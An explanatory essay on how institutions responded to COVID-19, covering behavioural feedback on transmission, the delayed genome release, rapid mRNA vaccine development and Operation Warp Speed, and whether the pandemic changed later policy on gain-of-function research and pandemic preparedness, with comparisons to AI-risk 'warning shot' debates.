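Deaths therefore tend towards 400 a day wherever they start. They usually overshoot first, because people are reacting to infections from about three weeks earlier. Martin reported in a later comment that R in the United States had swung above and below 1, as this predicts.

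Suppose the government traces contacts well enough to lower R by another 0.5 at every level of fear. Deaths settle at 300 a day instead of 400, but R still ends up at 1, because people relax a little as the danger falls. This complicates Martin's view that planning simply adds to the effect of fear. A study that looks only for lasting differences in R could also miss a policy that saves 100 lives a day.

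Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2020) found that in every country and US state they studied, the growth of daily deaths fell to about zero within 20 to 30 days of the 25th death, and then stayed around zero or below. Deaths occur about three weeks after infection, so infections must have stopped growing within roughly a week of the 25th death. That was a quick reaction, measured from the first visible deaths. But most governments were imposing similar restrictions at the time, so the pattern can't show whether infections stopped growing because people were afraid or because of the restrictions.

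Official measures and people's own precautions may both have been needed to stop the waves of infection. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany*, which modelled the country's epidemic in 2021, found that neither would have been enough alone. The paper urges caution about the exact numbers because its simulations assume, for instance, that the government would have kept to the same measures during a much larger epidemic.

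A stable R can still mean many deaths, because it keeps them near the level that frightens people into caution. Governments that wanted fewer deaths had to push R well below 1 and keep it there after people stopped being afraid. European lockdowns temporarily lowered R to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan's lowered it to about 0.4.

### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert described a similar forecasting mistake in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He argued that people who predict the future often underestimate how much others will do to avoid a disaster, and assume that society will sleepwalk into it. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that programmers largely fixed before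 2000.

Part of the trouble is that people confuse warnings with predictions. "There will be a disaster if nobody acts" can be true even when a disaster is unlikely, because somebody will probably act. A model in which R never falls is a poor forecast, though it may be useful as a warning.

Schubert wrote about sleepwalk bias in 2016, so the idea was not an excuse invented after the lockdowns. But the examples are mostly disasters that did not happen, and a list of wars and financial crises that people saw coming and failed to prevent might suggest the opposite bias. Schubert claimed only that sleepwalk bias is a reason to be somewhat less pessimistic, and that other considerations may outweigh it. Schubert also quoted an economist friend who suggested that economists often make the reverse mistake, because many of their models assume that people take the future fully into account.

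The response to COVID-19 in early 2020 was both slow and fast. Western governments largely ignored the threat through February, but by April they were acting on it. For other dangers, the important question is whether people act while they can still prevent the worst, which depends as much on how fast the danger grows as on how determined they are.

### Isolation protected the person isolating

One reader of Martin's post thought the reaction was strong only because staying at home was also the selfish thing to do, since people who avoided crowds protected themselves as well as others. According to this commenter, the forum's real mistake was failing to predict that everyone else would eventually hide from the virus, as its own members were doing. This would also explain why governments did so little in January and February, when few people in the West felt personally at risk.

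The American phone data support this objection, since people avoided shops without being ordered to. If the objection is right, we should expect a weaker reaction to dangers that individuals can't escape by protecting themselves. For example, nobody becomes much safer by giving up a technology that others continue to develop, and a company that stops working on it may lose business without reducing the danger much.

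Self-interest does not fully explain the response, however. Most young adults also obeyed the lockdowns, even though COVID-19 killed very few of them. Many may have overestimated their own risk or worried about their parents. Politicians also approved restrictions and spending far beyond what they needed to keep themselves safe. They acted in part because voters were frightened and hospitals were filling, so even this collective response may have depended on people seeing the danger and fearing for themselves or their families.

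## How vaccines were developed in under a year

Researchers began designing COVID-19 vaccines in the second week of January 2020, when most Western governments were still doing very little about the virus. Eleven months later, on 8 December, Britain gave the first dose outside a clinical trial. Developing a vaccine generally takes ten years or more.

### The genome and the days lost before it

Vaccine development could start once researchers outside China had the virus's genome, the full sequence of its genetic code. Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney made it public on behalf of a group led by Zhang Yongzhen of Fudan University in Shanghai. His short post, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (2020), appeared on a website where scientists exchange notes on pathogens. It is dated 10 January, but it was already 11 January in China, so accounts differ on the date.

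Three Chinese government laboratories had worked out the sequence before Zhang's group, by 3 January, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays*. A few days before the post, Chinese scientists announced that they had sequenced the virus, and researchers abroad called for the full details, CIDRAP's *China releases genetic data on new coronavirus, now deadly* reported at the time. The government laboratories released their sequences only after Zhang's group had published, according to The Independent's *China delayed releasing crucial coronavirus information, leaked WHO files show*. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after it published. The WHO publicly thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately", while its officials complained privately about the delays (Los Angeles Times' *China delayed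 releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020)).

Lili Ren, a virologist in Beijing, had submitted a nearly identical sequence even earlier, on 28 December, to GenBank, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). GenBank told her that the submission lacked some annotations. She did not send them, and on 16 January GenBank dropped the unpublished sequence from its queue, Firstpost reported. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China’s Lack of COVID-19 Transparency*, Republicans presented the episode as proof of Chinese secrecy. The episode does show that Chinese researchers had the sequence two weeks before the world did, but Ren's submission to a public American database suggests that she was not trying to keep it secret.

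CNN's Katherine Dillinger wrote that the two weeks lost to the delay could have been critical for vaccine development. The delay may have done more immediate harm to testing. When Thailand found the first case outside China, scientists in Bangkok worked out that the patient had a new coronavirus, but they had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

### How an mRNA vaccine works

The virus enters human cells by means of the spike proteins on its surface, which fit into molecules on the outside of the cell. If the immune system can recognise the spike, it can block the virus. Older vaccines usually contain a weakened or killed virus, or proteins from one. An mRNA vaccine contains only the instructions for making a protein. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the process:

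1. The manufacturer makes messenger RNA (mRNA), the kind of molecule that cells use as instructions for building proteins. This mRNA describes the spike.
2. The manufacturer wraps it in tiny particles of fat, because it could not enter a cell on its own.
3. After the injection, the person's cells follow the instructions and make spikes. The mRNA stays out of the cell nucleus, which holds the DNA.
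4. The immune system treats the spikes as foreign and produces antibodies and other defences, which are then ready for the real virus.

To adapt an mRNA vaccine to a new virus, a manufacturer mainly has to change the mRNA sequence and can keep the same fat particles and much the same equipment. Researchers therefore needed only the virus's genome sequence, which anyone could download, and not a sample of the virus. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) reports that preparing a protein vaccine for human trials typically takes more than a year, whereas mRNA takes a few weeks.

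### What researchers had ready

A sequence would have been much less useful without earlier work on the spike protein. The protein changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell. A vaccine works best if it shows the immune system the earlier shape, but the protein tends to change to the later one on its own.

After the MERS virus appeared in 2012, scientists at the NIH and several universities looked for a way to keep its spike in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell. They found that replacing two of the spike's amino acids with proline, which is rigid, did this. The same two replacements worked on the spikes of SARS and of a coronavirus that causes colds. The team chose MERS as a prototype for coronaviruses, expecting that another one might cause a pandemic. Before 2020 it had begun working with Moderna, a young American company that specialised in mRNA. Mice that received an mRNA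 vaccine for the stabilised MERS spike survived a lethal dose of the virus.

Within 24 hours of the genome's release, the researchers had made the two replacements in the new spike on a computer, without testing the result first. The NIH and Moderna finalized the vaccine's sequence on 13 January, two days after the genome came out in China. Moderna began making doses for human trials within five days of the release, while other researchers were starting the animal tests.

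Those tests included a check for whether the vaccine could make later infections worse, as some experimental vaccines against other viruses had. Corbett and colleagues gave some mice doses too weak to protect them fully, then infected them, and found no sign of this effect.

The two days of design therefore depended on years of research, and partly on luck. Corbett and colleagues count 24 other virus families that infect people. If the virus had come from a family that nobody had studied in this way, the same teams might have needed much longer to find a design that worked.

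### From design to authorisation

The table covers Moderna's vaccine and the one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech. Both used mRNA and the stabilised spike. The American authorisation dates come from the Congressional Research Service (2020).

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since 10 January |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Moderna and the NIH settle their design | 3 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 66 |
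| 29 May | Moderna's second-phase trial begins | 140 |
| 27 July | Both vaccines enter large trials | 199 |
| 8 December | Britain begins vaccinating with Pfizer's vaccine | 333 |
| 11 December | The United States authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 336 |
| 18 December | The United States authorises Moderna's vaccine | 343 |

Moderna spent about 1% of its development time on design and about 80% on human trials. Developers normally run these trials one after another. The first phase tests safety in a few dozen people, the second tests up to several hundred people for early signs that the vaccine works, and the third tests the vaccine on a large scale. Waiting for each result before paying for the next phase limits how much money a company can lose. In 2020 companies combined or overlapped some phases, but they all collected early safety data before starting their large trials.

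The large trials took time mainly because researchers had to wait for participants to fall ill. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people and gave half of them a placebo. It announced its first results in November, after 95 participants had caught COVID-19. Ninety of them had received the placebo and five the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases (1 − 5/90).

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government supported this work through Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of its health and defence departments. General Gustave Perna, who managed its operations, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that the departments had formalised it on 15 May 2020. The programme's main purpose was to carry out several slow steps at the same time.

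Companies usually wait until a vaccine has proved itself before building the capacity to mass-produce it. According to *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja et al., 2021), this adds at least six months between approval and mass vaccination. Operation Warp Speed paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) calls this "at-risk" investment because the government would lose its money if a vaccine failed.

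Operation Warp Speed reduced the risk of total failure by backing six candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that each candidate had a one-in-three chance of success. Backing only one would leave a two-thirds chance of ending up with no vaccine. Backing six would reduce that risk to (2/3)^6, or about 9%, if their chances were independent. Vaccines of the same type may fail for the same reason, so Warp Speed chose two candidates from each of three technologies. Only one of these technologies had previously produced a licensed vaccine, and it was not mRNA. By the end of January 2021, the candidate from Sanofi and GSK had not reached large trials, but the United States was already using two others.

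The US government gave Moderna money for research and development, whereas it promised Pfizer only that it would buy the vaccine once regulators had authorised it (Valverde, 2020, *How Pfizer's and Moderna's COVID-19 vaccines are tied to Operation Warp Speed*). Warp Speed therefore did not fund the development of Pfizer's vaccine, the first that Americans received, but having a guaranteed buyer made it safer for Pfizer to start production early.

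Putting one organisation in charge helped with practical problems that no company could solve alone. Manufacturers were waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had previously shipped within a week, so officials used emergency powers to give 18 supply contracts priority over other orders. Army engineers oversaw work to expand factories. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians, and officials asked the defence department to lend 16 people for quality control.

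Production still fell well short of the plan. Warp Speed's chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, a forecast BioCentury called too optimistic "by an order of magnitude". Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021.

### The budget and the cost of delay

GAO reports that the government had committed about $13 billion to Warp Speed's vaccines by the end of 2020. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) puts the programme's spending at $18 billion.

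Castillo and colleagues estimated that the pandemic was costing the world at least $1 trillion a month. They doubled the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output, about $500 billion a month, to allow for deaths, illness and lost schooling. At that rate, Warp Speed's $18 billion cost equals about 13 hours of losses from the pandemic. Even if only lost output counts, the program would have paid for itself by ending the pandemic about a day sooner. The $2 trillion relief act of March 2020 cost more than a hundred times as much as Warp Speed.

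The same figures suggest how much harm the late release of the genome may have done. NBER's *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (2021), a presentation of the same research, puts the toll in early 2021 at about 300,000 deaths a month. If every later step had come eight days sooner, the world might have avoided about 80,000 deaths and $270 billion in losses. These estimates are probably too high, because researchers who started their trials earlier might have waited longer for enough participants to fall ill.

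*Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026) compared $79.4 billion in development and delivery costs with benefits of $6.43 trillion to $64.3 trillion. The higher figure values health by what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying, and the lower one by what health systems typically spend to gain a year of healthy life. Even the lower figure is about 81 times the cost. Funders have nevertheless cut some research on pandemic vaccines, and American work on mRNA has been among the cuts since 2025.

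### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

The best-known estimate of the deaths prevented by vaccines comes from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They modeled the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, excluding China. For each country, they worked out how transmission must have changed over time to produce the deaths that occurred, given how many people had been vaccinated. They then reran the model with the same changes in transmission but no vaccines, and counted the additional deaths.

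"Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination" estimated from officially reported COVID-19 deaths that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. Many countries record deaths poorly, so the study also used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal year. This gave a higher estimate of 19.8 million, or 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have happened. About four fifths of the prevented deaths were due to direct protection of vaccinated people, and the rest to slower spread and less crowded hospitals.

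The stated range for the higher estimate, 19.1 to 20.4 million, makes it look more certain than it is. Many countries lack the records needed to count excess deaths, so researchers had to estimate them. The model also assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Many rich countries reopened in 2021 because most of their people had been vaccinated, but in the model they reopen even without vaccines, which leads to millions of deaths. Real governments would probably have kept or restored restrictions, so vaccines may have prevented fewer deaths than the model estimates. However, vaccines also spared people more months of lockdown, a benefit the estimate doesn't include.

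A team including John Ioannidis of Stanford University made a much lower estimate, that vaccines prevented 2.5 million deaths from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million (Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024*). Such estimates depend heavily on how deadly an infection was and how many people would have caught the virus without vaccines. The eightfold disagreement is a good reason not to quote "20 million lives" as a fact, but it makes little difference to whether the vaccines were worth the money. Even at 2.5 million deaths, the first year's $79.4 billion comes to about $32,000 per death prevented, excluding the cost of later doses.

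The benefits were also unevenly spread. By Watson and colleagues' higher estimate, vaccines prevented about 8 million deaths in high-income countries and 180,000 in low-income ones. Another 600,000 people would have lived if every country had vaccinated 40% of its eligible population by the end of 2021, as the WHO had hoped.

### Whether it could have been faster

In March 2020, the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed testing vaccines with challenge trials. In these trials, researchers give young, healthy volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the virus by chance. Such a trial needs perhaps a hundred people and can show within weeks whether the vaccine works.

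A challenge trial, which deliberately infects volunteers, could have saved at most roughly the 15 weeks between the start of the large trials in July 2020 and their first results in November. It would probably have saved less, because researchers first had to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose. There was also no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill. Results from people in their twenties would have been weak evidence of how well a vaccine protected the elderly, who needed it most, and regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people. Britain did run a challenge trial, but it infected its first volunteers only in March 2021 and did not test a vaccine. Challenge trials might have worked better if someone had prepared for them in January 2020.

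Building more factories sooner looks more promising, because limited supply held back vaccination for most of 2021. Castillo and colleagues estimated what different amounts of production capacity would be worth over two years. They measured capacity in courses, where a course is all the doses one person needs.

| Courses the world can make in a year | Benefit | Time to vaccinate 70% of people in rich countries | Time to vaccinate 70% of the world |
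|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | 16.5 months | 33.7 months |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | 11.5 months | 23.0 months |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | 9.0 months | 17.6 months |
| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | 7.5 months | 14.4 months |

Castillo and colleagues assumed the world had capacity for 3 billion vaccine courses a year. At that level, each course of annual capacity was worth about $5,800, yet manufacturers were selling courses for $6 to $40. Companies therefore had little reason to build as much capacity as the world needed. They also had little reason to hurry, because they earned the same for a dose whether they delivered it in one month or twelve. Castillo and colleagues wanted governments to pay for capacity as well as doses. Athey and colleagues cite a model in which the United States should have spent over three times as much as it did, on 27 vaccine candidates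 instead of six. That spending would still have been less than the cost of two days of the pandemic, at $1 trillion a month.

These economists had been urging governments to spend more since 2020, so they were not neutral. They also assumed that the pandemic would be over once 70% of people had had a vaccine, which new variants soon made untenable. But most of the deaths prevented in Watson and colleagues' model came from direct protection, which didn't depend on reaching any threshold, so the argument for more factories holds even if the trillions in the table are too high.

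### Why vaccines came faster than containment

Vaccine researchers shared two advantages with Taiwan and South Korea. An earlier outbreak had prepared them, and they risked little by starting early. If the virus had disappeared in February, Moderna and the NIH would have lost some laboratory time and a batch of unused doses. They could start without closing schools or persuading the public of anything.

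Developing a vaccine also required far less cooperation than containing the virus. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished "best-shot" problems, where everyone benefits from the most successful attempt, from "weakest-link" problems, where the least successful attempt determines the result. One good vaccine can protect people in every country that obtains it, even if every other candidate fails. Containment is closer to a weakest-link problem, because travelers from a country that still has the virus can bring it back to one that has eliminated it.

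Incentives also favoured speed. Companies could expect to sell a successful vaccine, and politicians could take credit for it without first asking voters for sacrifices. Trump, who had played down the virus in February, promoted Warp Speed enthusiastically. The programme's failures cost money but put no one out of work, so the United States could back several vaccines at once, whereas in February it had relied on a single test.

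Scientists moved early, but the government again reacted strongly but late. Warp Speed began four months after the genome's release, when COVID-19 had already killed more than 80,000 Americans. It worked so well partly because researchers and a few funders had not waited for it. If officials had signed the same contracts in February, factories might have been ready months sooner.

### Britain's vaccine taskforce and its AI successor

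Britain used a similar approach. In spring 2020 it set up a Vaccine Taskforce under Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who reported directly to the prime minister. The taskforce bought several types of vaccine before anyone knew which would work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* attributes the country's speed to the taskforce, the government's willingness to fund vaccines at risk, the drug regulator's new methods, and scientific networks that existed before the pandemic. The inquiry was far more critical of the government's other decisions that spring.

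In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, which it said was modelled on the vaccine taskforce. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was also a technology investor with direct access to the prime minister. That November the government turned it into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute recruited researchers from leading AI companies and began testing new models for dangerous abilities, in some cases before their release.

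The AI taskforce copied the vaccine taskforce's speed, outside leadership and direct line to the prime minister, but it had a different job. Bingham's vaccine taskforce offered companies money for something they already wanted to sell. The AI institute looks for faults in products that companies want to release, and it began with no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release.

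## Whether the pandemic changed policy on later pandemics

A warning shot is a harmful event, short of the worst case, that shows a larger danger is real. COVID-19 was a warning shot about future pandemics, some of which could be far deadlier. Many people who worry about AI hope that governments will take its risks seriously once a smaller disaster has frightened them. Governments' actions on pandemics since 2020 provide some evidence about whether that hope is justified.

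### Soares's test

By October 2022, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on AI risk, thought there was already enough evidence to judge whether the pandemic had changed policy. Early in 2021 he had urged people to do all they could to improve government policy on biological risks, because he saw that work as a practice run for AI. His main test, set out in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), was whether the world could agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it deadlier or more contagious, often to learn how it might evolve. He argued that if a pandemic that killed millions could not produce such a ban, a warning shot from AI would not produce the harder agreements that AI would need.

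Soares thought a ban on this research should be comparatively easy. Governments could stop much of it by withdrawing their funding, and he thought hardly anyone besides a few researchers wanted it to continue. AI companies, by contrast, expect to earn enormous sums, and the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet he judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". Governments were still paying for dangerous experiments and had put no serious money into useful preparation, such as the capacity to make vaccines.

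Scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but the test does not depend on the answer, because a pandemic of any origin shows how much harm an escaped pathogen could do. The test is weaker in another respect. Many microbiologists oppose a ban on gain-of-function research on the merits, so a government that declines to impose one may simply agree with them. Soares allowed that experts might name a better target, but he thought the world was not close to coordinating on that scale for any target.

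### Money for preparation

President Joe Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness. Congress had dropped the money by the time the plan became the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022. One reader of Soares's post thought supporters of the funding had enough connections to get it onto the agenda but too little public backing to protect it from competing demands.

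Biden asked for $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness in his 2023 budget. *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, a polemical essay written almost six years after the outbreak, compares this request with the European Union's health emergency authority, HERA, and the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare.

| Programme | Planned or pledged | Provided when the essay was written | Share |
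|---|---|---|---|
| US preparedness plan | $88.2 billion | about $0.77 billion | under 1% |
| HERA, 2022 to 2027 | €4.5 billion | €3.6 billion | 81% |
| Pandemic Fund | $3 billion | $3.1 billion | 103% |

The essay gives HERA's total as €3.28 billion, but the four amounts it lists add up to the €3.6 billion shown here. Some readers pointed out that, with either total, the table doesn't fit the essay's title well. The Pandemic Fund received what donors had pledged, although it was still seeking another $1 billion, and HERA had two years left to receive the rest of its money. Only the American plan collapsed, because Congress never approved it. One reader therefore doubted that governments had forgotten the pandemic, and suspected that most had never cared much about preparing for the next one.

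The American plan would probably have been worth its cost. The essay values the healthy life that Americans lost to the pandemic at about $5 trillion. If a comparable pandemic has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, a figure one reader suggested, the expected loss is $50 billion a year. The plan would have cost about $17.6 billion a year, so it would have needed to reduce that loss by only about 35% to pay for itself. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward spending on preparedness before the pandemic, and this seems to have remained true afterward.

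In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. mRNA technology had made it possible to design vaccines quickly in 2020, so the cuts probably make it harder to respond quickly to the next virus.

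### The American ban on gain-of-function research

On Soares's main test, the United States eventually acted. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directing officials to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write a permanent policy. The order cites COVID-19 as having revealed the risk.

Trump signed the executive order on gain-of-function research the day before a Biden administration policy was due to take effect. Universities had already prepared for the Biden policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Marc Lipsitch, who had helped propose challenge trials for vaccines and had long criticized the government's policy on risky research, gave the Biden policy an A minus when Zimmer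 and Mueller (2024) asked him about it.

The order set three deadlines:

| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA | 3 August 2025 | Still missing in mid-September 2025 |
| Permanent policy on gain-of-function research | 2 September 2025 | Issued 20 July 2026 |
| Strategy for research without federal money | 1 November 2025 | In July 2026, the new policy left further measures to a working group |

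The suspensions also went badly at first. In July 2025 the NIH, the main American funder of medical research, suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 projects on the disease among them. ASM (2025), the American microbiologists' society, told the NIH in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were hampering work on treatments and tests.

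People who wanted a ban were unhappy too, because the list contained almost no research on viruses. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025), Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of such research, said that NIH staff responsible for virology had "simply nullified" the order by not reporting their own projects. He counted dozens of projects that should have stopped. This is one opponent's account of the staff's motives, but the list shows that the order had not reached the research that most worried its supporters. In August the NIH let go two advisers who had favoured strict rules.

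The policy that finally appeared, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is much more definite. It forbids federal funding for a project that meets two conditions:

1. The project aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines and recreating an extinct one.
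2. The result could do serious harm to society, for instance by filling hospitals.

Before an agency can fund a project that might meet both conditions, a single national review body must advise whether the project meets them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The ban does not cover private research at institutions that take no federal money, and according to the policy, stopping all such work would require a new law. The ban also exempts most purely computational work, including designing new pathogens on a computer. The policy only encourages other countries to follow. Projects the NIH had already flagged were to stay paused until it published detailed guidance, which was due in mid-November 2026 according to the NIH's notice on the policy (2026).

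Much of the policy's effect depends on that guidance. Lipsitch thought the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The microbiologists' society told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer laboratories and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease.

It is also unclear how much the pandemic changed policy by serving as a warning. The Obama administration had paused funding for some of this research in 2014, before the pandemic, and the first Trump administration allowed it again in 2017. The pandemic probably helped bring about the 2026 ban, but partly because Kennedy and the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, believe that such research created the virus. The same administration cancelled the mRNA projects, and officials who blamed the pandemic on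 something else might have drawn a different lesson from it.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO. Its most contested part is an annex on sharing pathogens and their genetic sequences, along with the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Countries have been negotiating the annex since July 2025, and the agreement cannot take effect until they adopt it. The agreement does not ban gain-of-function research.

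Faster sharing of pathogen samples and data would address failures like the late release of the virus's genome in January 2020. But many developing countries will not promise to hand over pathogens unless they are assured of receiving the resulting products. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African governments have proposed that samples and data stay with the countries or regions that collected them. To gain access, a manufacturer would have to accept that country's or region's terms and sign a contract with the WHO to share the benefits.

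These countries have good reason to be wary, because COVID-19 vaccines prevented far more deaths in rich countries than in poor ones during the first year of vaccination. The delay therefore seems to reflect an ordinary conflict of interest more than forgetfulness, and another pandemic would not necessarily resolve that conflict.

The negotiators don't seem to be in a hurry. After a week of talks in September 2026, some delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). In November, the negotiators aimed to have the annex ready for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). That would be more than seven years after the WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency.

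Even a finished agreement would not include the United States. Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Moderna and Pfizer are both American, so an agreement to share vaccines will be weaker without the United States. Countries have agreed on less ambitious changes, including the new alarm level in the health regulations.

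### Replies to Soares

Several readers thought Soares had generalised too much from one case. Governments reacted strongly to the attacks of September 2001. They also helped to fix the Y2K fault, set up programmes to track asteroids and paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, in some cases before anyone was harmed. One commenter suggested that action depends on conditions such as whether decision-makers feel personally at risk, whether the harm has a clear date and whether somebody has a plan ready. Y2K had an exact date and a known remedy, but nobody knows when the next pandemic will come, which may help explain why preparing for it is so easy to postpone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, added that governments are large and inconsistent enough to fail at one task and succeed at a harder one.

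A British reader had found pandemic policy easy to influence and was disappointed only that so few people were trying. The reader also asked what the failed American "valiant effort" had consisted of, since nobody had listed the campaigns. This objection is serious, because we can't test whether governments can be persuaded unless somebody has tried hard to persuade them. But Britain is not a clear success, because its government acted too late again in the autumn of 2020.

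Others thought Soares was judging too early. Campaigners outside the AI world often expect a major law to take six to ten years, and advisers who were junior in 2020 will be more senior when the next crisis comes. Soares had some sympathy with this but doubted that good advisers have much effect. He wrote that anyone relying on them needs to explain why they would be so much more influential in 2041 than in 2021.

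Another reader pointed out that companies could respond even if governments did not. A frightening incident might lead the main AI developers to slow their releases or work harder on safety, which could give researchers a couple more years.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, responded to the examples of past success. He wrote that Soares believed AI was a much harder problem than any that governments had solved, including Y2K, asteroids and nuclear weapons, but did not believe that governments always fail. Bensinger argued that a plan that relies on governments therefore needs some sign that at least one of them can do far better than any has before. In his view, the pandemic was a rare chance to look for that sign, and campaigners could not even get governments to do as well as they had on Y2K. He still thought it worth trying to improve policy, but preferred plans that would work without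 better policy.

### Which side the record favours

In 2022, a reader asked Soares whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would change his mind. A restriction came only in 2025, but the question still applies, because anyone who counted the lack of a ban as evidence for pessimism must count a ban as evidence against it.

Suppose someone in 2022 gave governments a 20% chance of responding well to a warning shot from AI, and thought a ban was 60% likely if governments were that capable and 30% likely if they were not. Their estimate should fall to 12.5% if no ban happened and rise to about 33% if one did.

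Bensinger's argument implies that these two chances should be closer together. If AI is much harder than anything governments have managed, even a government that could ban gain-of-function research would probably fail at AI, so we would learn little from a ban. But then we also learned little from the lack of a ban in 2022, and the pessimism has to be based on the difficulty of AI itself.

Soares was too pessimistic about what one government might do, since the United States now forbids federal funding for the research he wanted to stop. He has been right so far about the world as a whole. No global ban exists or seems close, the largest preparedness plan received under 1% of its intended funding, and the Pandemic Agreement is not in force. His test was about international agreements, so the record supports him there, but the US funding ban supports his critics' view that a warning shot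 can change national policy at all. Their argument for patience also looks better than it did in 2022, although the ban came more than six years after the pandemic began and still leaves out private laboratories.

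## What the fast and slow cases have in common

Institutions with much the same information in early 2020 took very different amounts of time to act on it. The table compares nine of them. The doublings assume that infections doubled about every five days in China, every 3.4 days in the United States (the rate around Seattle) and every three days in Europe.

| Case | Signal | Effective action | Doublings between | Who could decide alone | Who bore the cost | What was ready |
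|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 14 January: officials privately warn of a pandemic | 23 January: Wuhan closes | about 2 | National leaders | People in Wuhan | Emergency plans, which officials activated in secret |
| WHO | 22 January: outbreak probably meets the criteria | 30 January: emergency declaration, with little effect | about 2 | Director-general, after consulting a committee | Countries that might lose trade | An alarm with no intermediate level |
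| US testing | 10 February: laboratories report faulty kits | 29 February: FDA lets other laboratories test | 5 to 6 | The FDA | Patients, if a test was wrong | One test design |
| Italy | 21 February: cluster around Codogno | 9 March: national lockdown announced | 5 to 6 | The government | The whole population | No democratic example to follow |
| Britain | 5 March: first death in England | 23 March: lockdown | 6 | The government | The whole population | No plan for a lockdown |
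| Seattle technology companies | 25 February: executives see projections | 4 March: staff work from home | 2 to 3 | Chief executives | The companies and their staff | Tools for remote work |
| Taiwan | 31 December: Wuhan reports its cluster | 31 December: inspections of flights begin | 0 | Health officials | Travellers | Command centre, masks, insurance records |
| South Korea | 20 January: China confirms spread between people | 4 February: first test kit authorised | not applicable (few cases) | Health officials | Test makers, if their kits failed | Emergency approval of tests |
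| Moderna and the NIH | 10 January: genome published | 13 January: vaccine design settled | under 1 | The two partners | Their funders | A method for stabilising the spike |

South Korea took 15 days to authorise a test, almost as long as Italy took to lock down, but South Korea started with only a few cases.

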